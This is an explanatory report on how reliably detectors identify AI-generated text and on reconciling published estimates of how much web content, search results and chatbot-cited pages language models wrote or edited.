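Detectors are less reliable on short texts, which give them few tokens to average or compare. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars caught 62% of AI texts of up to ten words but flagged 35% of human texts of that length. At 11 to 50 words, it caught 97% of AI texts and still flagged 18% of human ones. The open Pangram model needs at least 50 words. Studies of the web therefore leave out very short pages, and they can't measure how many individual posts, comments or reviews are AI-made.

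*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that models have a recognisable style when they write but not when they edit, although some words reveal AI editing. "Notably", for example, was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. A study that counts edited text as AI-made could therefore get very different results from the two detectors.

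Binoculars uses a pair of models called Falcon, which write poorly in many languages and so are unreliable for measuring how predictable text in those languages is. Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English AI text that Visokay and colleagues used, compared with 36% for the open Pangram model and 71% for the commercial Pangram 4. Without a correction, AI text would seem rarer outside English than it is.

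Detectors have also mistaken English written by non-native speakers for AI text. Research from 2023 found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays from an English-language test. Binoculars, another detector, later classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners correctly, so not all detectors have this fault.

### When one flag in six is wrong

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong flags if most sites are human-written. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of human-written sites. Of 10,000 sites, it correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 95, so about one in six flags is wrong.

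| Machine-written share of 10,000 sites | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 75 | 3% |

The detector is the same in every row, but AI text was rare in early 2023, so a flag on a page from then is much weaker evidence than the same flag on a page from 2026.

### Correcting the total

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct the share it flags. The correction uses specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. A detector flags some AI-made pages correctly and some human pages wrongly:

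flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The open Pangram model caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English text in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022. If it flags 20% of a set of pages, the corrected share of AI-made pages is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. The raw figure is too low because the missed AI-made pages outnumber the wrongly flagged human-written ones.

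If the same detector flags 6%, the corrected share is 0.015 / 0.675, or 2.2%, and most of the flags are wrong. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above that. An uncorrected series would therefore start too high and end too low, understating the growth of AI text.

The corrected share depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the detector caught only half of the AI-made pages, a flagged share of 20% would mean a true share of 34%. If it wrongly flagged 28.5% of human-written pages, the formula would give a negative share, which is impossible, so the assumed error rate would have to be wrong for those pages.

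The formula corrects a total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Even a good estimate of how many stories AI wrote that year would not settle whether AI wrote this one.

### Measuring the errors on real web pages

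Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between 2019 and 2026, and ran Binoculars on the pages that contained English. People wrote nearly all web text before 2022, so they treated flags on pages from 2019 to 2021 as false positives. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On the old web pages, the rates were higher and varied widely:

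| Pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The open Pangram model's false positives were concentrated on particular sites, so repeated page templates may have caused many of them. The researchers also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages in the sample that the open model had flagged, which supports treating those flags as errors.

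In Visokay and colleagues' model, false-positive rates vary with a page's language, domain type and length, and with how central its site is in the web's network of links. A single correction for the whole web would therefore be too large for some pages and too small for others.

Misses are harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of web pages that are known to be AI-made. The researchers estimated them from collections of labelled texts, leaving out any collection used to train the detector being tested. Including those collections would have raised the open Pangram model's apparent sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated amount of AI text on the web by about a fifth. Because the labelled texts don't cover every kind of page, the researchers estimated sensitivity for each detector and language, but not for each kind of page.

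The model estimates the error rates and the true share together, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the range around the result. It also lets the error rates change once after 2021, since both the web and the AI models writing for it have changed. Without this change, the estimate for August 2026 would be 27.7% instead of 23.6%, but the model would fit the data much worse. In a small trial that let false-positive rates keep changing, the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. A rise in flags can come from more AI text or more false positives, and the newer pages alone aren't enough to tell which.

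The detector Binoculars did much worse on web pages than in benchmarks. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in benchmark collections, but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that the open Pangram model flagged. Visokay and colleagues concluded that it was close to uninformative on single pages.

### Judging a whole site

DeGenTWeb, the system that He and Govindan used to find machine-written sites, also uses Binoculars but classifies whole sites rather than individual pages. It extracts the main text of each page and discards pages that have fewer than 200 tokens, are mostly lists or fragments, or mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. Only about a fifth of the pages in the main Common Crawl sample passed these filters. DeGenTWeb classifies a site only if at least 15 pages remain.

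It then calculates a Binoculars score for each of the 15 pages and summarises the scores by their nine deciles, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall. A simple classifier uses the deciles to label the site as mostly machine-written or not. A human-written site may have a few pages with low scores, but on a machine-written site most of the scores are low.

To train and test the classifier, the researchers took 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and made machine-written copies of 1,172 old sites by having a language model replace the main text of each page. The classifier missed 15.2% of machine-written sites when it checked one page per site. When it checked 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It also missed 2% to 3% of the sites the researchers made in April 2025 with two commercial website builders, Wix and B12. Sites with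 human text that a model had only polished almost always passed as human, so DeGenTWeb's counts leave out most AI-assisted writing.

At these rates, DeGenTWeb would catch about 490 of the 500 machine-written sites in the example of 10,000 sites and wrongly flag 11 human-written ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be wrong. But such tests can overstate accuracy. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) describes an earlier version that classified all 120 test sites correctly but wrongly flagged 16 of 1,315 real sites from before ChatGPT, or 1.22%. The current version has a much lower false-positive rate, but newer language models have made it miss far more machine-written sites.

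### Newer models escape the cheap detectors

Wix overhauled its website builder in September 2026. When He and Govindan made 67 new sites with it, DeGenTWeb detected none of them. The typical page's Binoculars score was 0.86 on the old Wix sites and 0.97 on the new ones, which is about the same as human writing.

The researchers then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site made with Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol, and most of those made with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most of the sites made with MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

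Pangram's commercial detector still recognised the new Wix text. It correctly classified all 660 blog posts the researchers sampled from the new sites, as well as 660 human pages from 2014. That test cost about $100. Checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for DeGenTWeb with Binoculars, so the researchers kept Binoculars and described their results as lower bounds.

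Recent estimates could be much too low. If 30% of new sites are machine-written, but half of those come from models that DeGenTWeb can't detect, DeGenTWeb will flag only about 15% of new sites. As site owners switch to newer models, the measured share could level off or fall while the real share keeps rising. This, He and Govindan suspect, explains a dip in their figures for sites that first appeared in the second half of 2025.

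Estimates based on the open Pangram model are probably too low as well, though by less. Visokay and colleagues measured its misses on text from models released in 2025 or earlier, and their correction allows for a single change in sensitivity rather than a continuing decline. For languages other than English, their method could instead overestimate AI's share of pages. They regard their 36% sensitivity for those languages as a minimum, and the estimate will be too high if the open model catches more than they assume.

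The commercial detector Pangram seems to give the most reliable figures for recent text, but relying on it makes several studies dependent on one company. Pangram Labs gave free credits to Visokay and colleagues and a research grant to Dolezal and colleagues. Both groups report that the company had no influence on their work. Pangram's detectors also tend to miss the same texts. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Pangram's open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated detectors would be.

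### No detector measures quality

A detector estimates how a text was made, not whether it is accurate, useful or well written. When Hans and colleagues ran the Binoculars detector on random strings of tokens, the average score was about 1.35, further towards the human end of the scale than real human writing. The strings were gibberish, but a language model would have been unlikely to produce them.

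Pangram's classifiers learn from labels that record who or what wrote a text and how much a model edited it, but not whether the text is true. The plumber's accurate page about boilers and the Tasmanian page about a nonexistent hot spring could therefore get the same score. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) points out that researchers in the field have no common understanding of which uses of AI text are harmful, so there is no agreed standard of harm that a detector could learn instead.

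## How much of what is published is AI-made

In August 2026, about a quarter of the crawlable web pages with enough text to test contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. Among new English pages and articles, the share is probably between a third and a half. Published estimates range from 10% to 74%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### Pages already online

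The broadest estimate of the share of existing web pages with AI-made text comes from Visokay and colleagues, who studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model wrote or revised (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 words), which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had collected.

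AI text is more common on pages in English. It appeared on 32.8% of pages wholly in English, 20.2% of pages in English and another language, and 17.0% of pages with no English. In February 2023, the gap between pages wholly in English and pages with no English was only 0.6 percentage points. The figure for pages with no English is the least certain, because estimates from other plausible versions of the researchers' model range from 13.3% to 18.4%.

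Commercial addresses had far more AI text than those of public institutions. The share was 29.5% on .com, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Part of the gap arises because .com pages are more often in English. After the researchers adjusted for language, page length and position in the web's network of links, .com fell to 26.4% and .gov rose to 7.5%, so most of the gap remained. AI text was also about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more (30.2%) as on shorter ones.

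Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Pew drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from July 2026, and ran the open Pangram model on them. In the July snapshot, Pew found significant signs of AI on 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry such a date in their code, and they may not be typical of the rest.

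### New pages, articles and sites

Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive to estimate how much of what is newly published on the web is AI-made. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled pages that the Archive had just collected for the first time. They ran a commercial version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of the remaining pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The true share may have been somewhat higher, because old pages that the Archive discovered late would count as new.

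Graphite took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. AI had written most of the text in 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. The share was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

He and Govindan used DeGenTWeb to count whole sites. They sorted 117,069 English sites from Common Crawl by the date of each site's earliest sampled page. Machine-written sites made up 2.0% of those that first appeared in late 2022, 25.0% in early 2025 and 20.9% in early 2026. The early 2026 figure is based on only 2,839 sites. Across the whole sample, which includes many older sites, the share was 7.3%.

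The highest estimate based on a large sample comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. He and Govindan cite its 2025 study of 900,000 pages, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*.

| Source | What it counted | Date | Detector | Stock or flow | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | Stock | 23.6% |
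| Visokay and colleagues | Pages wholly in English | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | Stock | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Stock | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Flow since late 2022 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, AI-assisted ones included | Mid-2025 | Pangram 3 | Flow | 35% |
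| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Flow | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, mostly machine-written | Early 2026 | Binoculars | Flow | 20.9% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI content | 2025 | – | Flow | 74% |

### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference is between the stock of all existing pages and the flow of new ones. Pages unchanged since before ChatGPT's launch can't contain its writing, so they lower any estimate for the stock. Pew's figures are 10% for all pages and 35% for pages published since the launch. If its dated pages are typical, those newer pages make up about 29% of the total, because 35% of 29% is 10%.

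Estimates of how much new content is AI-made also cover different periods. Pew's 35% is an average for everything published since late 2022, including 2023, when AI text was less common, while Graphite's 49.9% covers a single recent quarter. If Graphite's share rose steadily between the dates it reports, and people published the same number of articles each month, its average since ChatGPT's launch would be just under 40%, much closer to Pew's figure.

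Graphite's share is also higher than the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found for mid-2025, probably because the two studies sampled different kinds of pages. Graphite accepted only articles and lists with a label in their code that identifies them to search engines as articles, while Dolezal and colleagues also included pages such as company profiles and product descriptions. Site owners who add the label probably care about search rankings, and blog posts written to attract searches are an obvious use for AI. The studies also treated AI-assisted text differently, but that would have made Graphite's share lower, since Graphite counted only articles that were mostly AI and Dolezal and colleagues counted all AI-assisted text.

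Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI, mostly in small local papers, so the estimate that half of new articles are AI-made doesn't extend to edited news.

Counting sites instead of pages usually gives a lower figure. Suppose AI wrote every page on 20 of 100 equal-sized sites and a fifth of the pages on the other 80. A count of mostly machine-written sites gives 20%, but AI wrote 36% of the pages. Mixed sites like these seem to be common. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-like. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, about 1% of sites met the same test. DeGenTWeb would miss many of these mixed sites, because their older human-written pages offset the newer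 ones. It also misses text from many recent models, so all its shares are minimums.

Studies of English pages overstate AI's share of the web as a whole. In Visokay and colleagues' data, only 36% of the pages with enough text are wholly in English, and applying the English figure to the whole web would overstate AI's share by nine percentage points.

How AI-assisted text is classified makes little difference to most of these studies, because detectors find little of it. Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% a mixture. But detectors often miss light editing, so the true number of articles that a model helped with could be much larger. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA, told Axios that the relationship between humans and AI was now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS,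 2026). Ahrefs' 74% fits this description better than Graphite's count does, because it covers any page that includes some AI content. Such a page could be entirely machine-written or a human essay with one generated paragraph, so the figure can't be compared directly with the others.

### One detector, two very different answers

None of these differences fully explains why Pew found AI on 10% of English pages in July 2026 and Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8% a month later. Both studies estimated the AI share of existing pages, sampled from Common Crawl and used the open Pangram model. At the growth rate Visokay and colleagues measured, a month accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap.

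Much of the gap probably comes from pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues excluded them, while Pew mentions no minimum length in its methodology, so a contact form or a photo gallery with a few captions could be in Pew's sample and lower its result. Pew may also have included pages partly in another language, where AI text is less common, since it specifies only that the pages were in English.

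The detector's errors also affect the estimate, and Pew did not correct for them. Its method flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and it must also have missed some AI text. If the open model caught 72% of the AI text on Pew's pages, as it did in a benchmark, the corrected share would be 12.7%.

These adjustments bring the two results much closer:

| English pages with AI text | Share |
|---|---|
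| Visokay and colleagues, pages wholly in English | 32.8% |
| After adding pages in English and another language | 27.6% |
| After also adding pages with too little text, as if none contained AI writing | 16.0% |
| Pew, after correcting for detector errors | 12.7% |
| Pew, as published | 10% |

The third row assumes that 42% of English pages have too little text, the same proportion as in the whole archive. If Pew's sample contained only pages entirely in English, the comparable figure would be 19.0% rather than 16.0%.

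Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison. They estimated that the open model would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages if they kept short pages and did not extract the main text. They wrote that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range, and they did not show how they calculated the range.

Different cutoffs may help explain the remaining gap. The open model gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and Pew counted a page as AI-made if it scored at least 0.2. Visokay and colleagues' cutoff seems to have flagged pages more readily. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, compared with 1% for Pew's.

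But the cutoff is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pew also ran a commercial version of Pangram on 62,370 of its pages. The two versions agreed on 96% of them and gave similar overall shares, partly because Pew had chosen the cutoff of 0.2 to make their results match. Still, the commercial version misses less AI text in tests. If it also found AI on only about a tenth of the pages, Pew's cutoff probably didn't cause Pew to miss much AI text, and the corrected figure of 12.7% may be too high.

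The two studies gave their detectors different text. Visokay and colleagues used software to extract the main text of each page. Pew used the body text that Common Crawl supplies, which can include menus, notices and footers. If a page has 150 words of AI-written product description and 400 words of menus and legal notices, the detector may classify the whole page as human-written. Researchers could test this by running the open model on both kinds of text from the same 10,000 pages.

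The two studies' estimates are harder to reconcile for government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues' shares are about three times as high as Pew's on .com and .org, but about six times as high on .edu and .gov, at roughly 6% against 1%. Pew's sample had only 669 .gov pages in the first half of 2026, so its estimate is rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Where AI text is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot, and the rate used in either study could be slightly wrong.

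The two headline figures also measure different things. Pew's is closer to the share of all English pages that a crawler collects, including those with almost nothing to read. Visokay and colleagues' figure covers pages with at least a short paragraph of text, so it is more useful to someone who wants to know who wrote the text on the web.

### Has growth stopped?

The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had barely changed in the five quarters to March 2026. Visokay and colleagues found that growth in AI's share of all pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. For pages wholly in English, the yearly rise went from 6.7 to 10.8 points.

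A constant flow share and a growing stock share are compatible, because new pages keep replacing older ones that people wrote. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are AI-made. In a year, 300 pages disappear, 30 of them AI-made, and 300 new ones take their place, half of them AI-made. The web then has 220 AI-made pages, so the stock share has risen from 10% to 22%. In general:

yearly change in stock = renewal rate × (flow share − stock share)

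The renewal rate is the share of pages that are new or completely rewritten each year, here 30%. The formula assumes that AI-made pages disappear as often as others. In the example, the stock share rises by 12 percentage points in the first year, 8.4 in the second and 5.9 in the third. If the flow share and renewal rate stay constant, growth slows each year and the stock share can never exceed 50%.

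The plateau Graphite found can therefore explain why the stock is still growing, but not why it is growing faster. The figures for English show the size of this mismatch. The first row is a rough average of Graphite's results, and the second is calculated from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates.

| | February 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI share of new articles | 35% | 50% |
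| Average AI share of pages online | 9% | 24% |
| Difference | 26 points | 26 points |
| Yearly growth in the share online | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Renewal rate needed to produce it | 26% | 42% |

The gap between the AI-made share of new material and that of existing material was about the same in both periods, so the existing share should have kept growing by about 6.7 points a year. If both studies are right, either the renewal rate must have risen by more than half, or the AI-made share must have risen much more among other new pages than among new articles.

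The renewal rate may well have risen. AI makes it cheaper to publish new pages, and machine-written sites have sped up their publishing while others have slowed down. Common Crawl has also changed how it chooses pages to avoid link spam, so its snapshots might contain more recent material even if the web had not changed. Owners could also be using AI to rewrite old pages, but this seems rare among articles that keep their original dates. Graphite's detectors flagged fewer than 2% of articles dated before ChatGPT's launch, and some of those flags must be errors.

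Other kinds of page alone can't easily explain the acceleration. If the renewal rate had stayed at 26%, AI would have had to write about 66% of all new English pages in the later period. Since its share of articles was only 50%, its share of other pages would have had to be above 66%. Smaller changes in both the renewal rate and AI's share of new pages would be enough. Values of 35% and 55%, respectively, would produce almost exactly the observed growth.

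The 35% AI share of new pages reported by Dolezal and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' English figures. If the share had stayed at 35% after mid-2025, the entire English web would have had to be new each year to produce a rise of 10.8 points. Either AI's share of new pages in general kept rising after the Dolezal study ended, or Visokay and colleagues' English figures are too high.

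The apparent plateau could be the result of detectors missing more AI text. If AI's real share of new articles rose from 50% to 60% while the share of AI articles that detectors missed rose from almost none to a sixth, the measured share would stay at 50%. This probably explains at least part of the dip in He and Govindan's figures, but it is less likely to explain Graphite's results. Graphite generated 2,000 articles with each of three recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each of its three detectors missed fewer than 2% of them on average. The three detectors also showed similar trends. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had rewritten, and its data end five months before Visokay and colleagues' data.

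The acceleration could also be a measurement error if the open Pangram model has begun to flag more human-written pages as AI-made. When Visokay and colleagues let false-positive rates keep changing in a small trial, AI's estimated share fell towards the end of the series.

Bestvater and colleagues' figures offer some support for the acceleration. AI's share of .com pages rose by about 1.9 percentage points a year between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, and by 3.9 points in the following year. Their sample was separate, but they used the same detector, so a growing number of false positives could have affected both studies. The commercial version of Pangram also showed AI's share rising in the snapshots Pew checked.

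Bestvater and colleagues also counted features of style, which doesn't require a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's launch, em dashes rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in late 2024 to 11.2 in early 2026. But words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became only about 10% more common and declined in the last six months. Neither trend reliably measures how much text is AI-made, because models' style changes from one version to the next and people may avoid words that readers associate with AI.

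The evidence that AI's share of existing pages is growing is much stronger than the evidence that this growth is speeding up. The next year or two should help show whether it is speeding up. If AI continues to write half of new pages and the renewal rate is 42%, its share of English pages should rise by about 7 points in the year after August 2026. Another rise of 11 points at the same renewal rate would mean AI was writing around 60% of new pages.

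### Where "90%" and "57%" come from

Two much higher figures have circulated for years. The first is an estimate that by 2026 "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated", which Harrison quoted in *Experts*. It comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the innovation unit of Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report attributed the estimate to unnamed experts.

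Europol's phrase "as much as" makes 90% an upper limit, and "may" makes even that uncertain. Europol also defined synthetic media as material that AI had "generated or manipulated", so a photograph retouched with AI could count. Harrison's headline left out all three qualifications and said that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026".

The number then spread without its source. Klein (2024) repeated it in a trends newsletter and, after a reader questioned it, traced it through the news site Futurism to Europol. UTS was still citing the figure in September 2026, in an article that also reported that few AI-generated pages appear in search results.

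Measurements of text do not support Europol's prediction. AI had written or edited about a quarter of existing web text by August 2026, and even Ahrefs' broad count of new pages put the share at 74%. Europol's figure also covered images, video and sound, so studies of text can't completely disprove it. But the figure is a forecast from unnamed experts, so it isn't evidence of how much content is AI-made and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

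The second claim, that AI generated 57% of the text on the internet, usually refers to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), a study of translation. The researchers found that much of the web's content exists in many languages at once, and that the low quality of these versions suggests machines translated them. In languages with little other material online, such translations make up a large part of all web content.

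Machine translation was common long before ChatGPT, and a translated page may have a human-written original. A percentage of translated text also doesn't apply to pages that exist in only one language. If a fifth of web text existed in several languages and machines had translated 57% of that, machine translation would account for about 11% of all web text.

Thompson and colleagues found signs that publishers were translating low-quality English material in bulk into many less widely used languages. The other estimates largely miss this kind of mass production. Visokay and colleagues treated pages from before 2022 as human-written, including any that older translation software had produced. Their 17.0% for pages with no English therefore measures text from recent language models, and the share that machines wrote or translated could be considerably higher.

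## How much of what people find and read is AI-made

No published study appears to have directly measured how much AI-made text people read. That would require recording which pages a representative group of people opened and running a detector on them. Indirect evidence from links, search results, chatbot citations and newspapers suggests that roughly 5% to 20% of visits to English web pages go to pages with AI-made text, well below the share of pages that contain it.

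### Records of what people open

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* came close to directly measuring how much of what people read is AI-made. Pew bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, who made about 2.5 million visits to 1.1 million addresses, and retrieved the text of the pages. Pew wanted to know how often people come across AI as a subject, so it searched the text for words related to AI and found them on 7% of the visits. That count would include a stock market story that mentioned an AI company but miss an AI-written recipe. Running an AI-text detector on the same pages would have given the share of visits that went to AI-written pages that month, although Pew's records left out apps, work devices and pages behind a login.

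*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also used browsing records, and weighted websites by the time households spent on them. The study was designed to estimate how much of people's online activity ChatGPT could replace, so it did not examine who wrote the pages.

Websites' traffic records are a poor substitute because many visits come from software. Fortune (2026) reported that AI traffic overtook human traffic for the first time in April, according to the internet services company Cloudflare.

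The closest available thing to a direct measure covers social media posts. Pangram Labs asked users of its browser extension, which flags AI text as they scroll, to share their results. According to PPC Land, the company collected 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Among posts of more than 250 words, the AI-generated share ranged from about 10% on Substack to 41% on LinkedIn, as The Decoder reported. The users had actually scrolled past these posts, which cannot be said of the text in any other study. But Pangram counted each post only once, so a post that 500 users saw counted as much as one that a single user saw. People who install an AI detector may also use social media differently from everyone else.

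### Pages that other sites link to

If popular sites attract more links, links might show roughly where readers go. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which gives a domain a higher score when more domains, and more important ones, link to it. The score can be read as the share of time someone following links at random would spend on that domain. They then divided the domains into six groups.

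The top group contains about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Yahoo, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of their pages. The bottom group, which makes up 90% of all domains, consists largely of the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The two least-linked groups include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text appeared on 27.5% of the bottom group's pages. The gap between the top and bottom groups hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of address.

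Those two groups accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. Much of that is because they hold 70.5% of the pages, but AI's share also rose faster there, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 on better-connected sites.

Visokay and colleagues define an estimate weighted by PageRank but don't report a result for it. The figures they do report are enough to work out a range:

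| Group of domains | Share of pages | Share of the random surfer's time | Pages with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most linked-to | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Second group | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Next three groups | 52.7% | 38.4% | Between 13.2% and 27.5% |
| Least linked-to | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

About 16% of the surfer's time would go to pages with AI text if the next three groups were all at 13.2%, and 21% if they were all at 27.5%. The true value should be between the two, below the 23.6% found by counting every page equally. The range is approximate because the middle two columns are averages for 2019 to 2026.

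Real readers arrive from searches, feeds, bookmarks and messages rather than by following links at random, and they return to sites they like. A domain can also collect a huge number of links without many readers, for example because it supplies software that other sites use. Owners can buy links too, as customers of the Russian network SAPE do. Because each page takes the score of its whole domain, a little-read page on Yahoo gets the same score as Yahoo's front page. The range of 16% to 21% is too high if readers are more concentrated on famous sites than links are, but it could be too low if feeds send many readers to obscure sites.

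### Search results

Two studies of search engines seem to disagree. AI wrote only 14% of the articles that Graphite found in Google's results. On Bing, He and Govindan found at least one machine-written site in the top ten results for 43.8% of how-to searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

Graphite's 14% is a share of articles, while He and Govindan's 43.8% is a share of searches. If 14% of results were AI-written and scattered at random, the chance that people wrote all ten results on a page would be 0.86 to the tenth power, or 22%. The other 78% of searches would show at least one AI-written result, so Graphite's figure would imply more searches with AI text than He and Govindan's does.

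The two are even closer when the Bing study is converted into a share of results. He and Govindan used the titles of 10,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow as queries and collected the top 20 results for each, about 200,000 in all. The 2,470 machine-written sites appeared an average of 6.1 times each, which makes about 15,100 results, or 7.5% of the total. But they could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites Bing returned, because most did not yield enough pages of prose. About 14% of the results from classified sites led to machine-written ones.

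The match with Graphite's figure is partly luck. A mostly machine-written site can still have a human-written page in the results, and vice versa. Each study also has its own errors. Axios reported that Surfer's detector, which Graphite used for its first study of published articles, wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. If the same error rates apply to the search results, Graphite's corrected share is about 10%. The share from He and Govindan's system, DeGenTWeb, is a minimum.

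Neither result applies to searches in general. Someone looking for how-to advice is likely to see more pages from publishers competing for visitors than someone typing the name of their bank would.

The studies disagree about ranking. Graphite says AI-generated articles tend to appear lower on Google than human-written ones. On Bing, machine-written sites ranked only slightly lower, with a median position of 12 compared with 11 for other sites. The earlier study of 2,000 searches by He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Google may be better than Bing at demoting AI text, or Graphite's searches may have had stronger human-written competition. Comparing positions also leaves out every page that a search engine has excluded from its results.

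Google probably does leave out some AI text, but much of the difference between Graphite's figures for AI's share of Google results (14%) and of new articles (about half) comes from the age of the pages. Search results include old pages, so it is fairer to compare them with AI's share of all existing pages. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates put that share at about 16% of English pages in January 2025 and 24% in October, when Graphite's search findings came out. These estimates include pages that AI had only edited, which would make the gap between them and Graphite's 14% look larger than it is.

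Bing shows even less sign of filtering. Machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the classified sites in Bing's results and 7.3% of those in He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample. The researchers attribute the difference to timing, since the searches took place in 2025 while the sample goes back to 2020.

### What chatbots cite

Many people now get answers from chatbots that search the web and list their sources. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Most of the questions came from real users' conversations with such systems. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers ran Pangram on the 19,154 whose text they could retrieve. It flagged about 16% of those as AI-generated.

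Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated pages among those it cited, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it divides 765 AI-generated pages by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't retrieve. If they retrieved the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the whole set, the share among the pages they checked would be about 10%.

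All these figures could also be too low because the detector misses some AI-made text. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI slop, and it classed 31% of them as human-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-made pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. That is probably an upper estimate, since people may have written some of the 105 articles.

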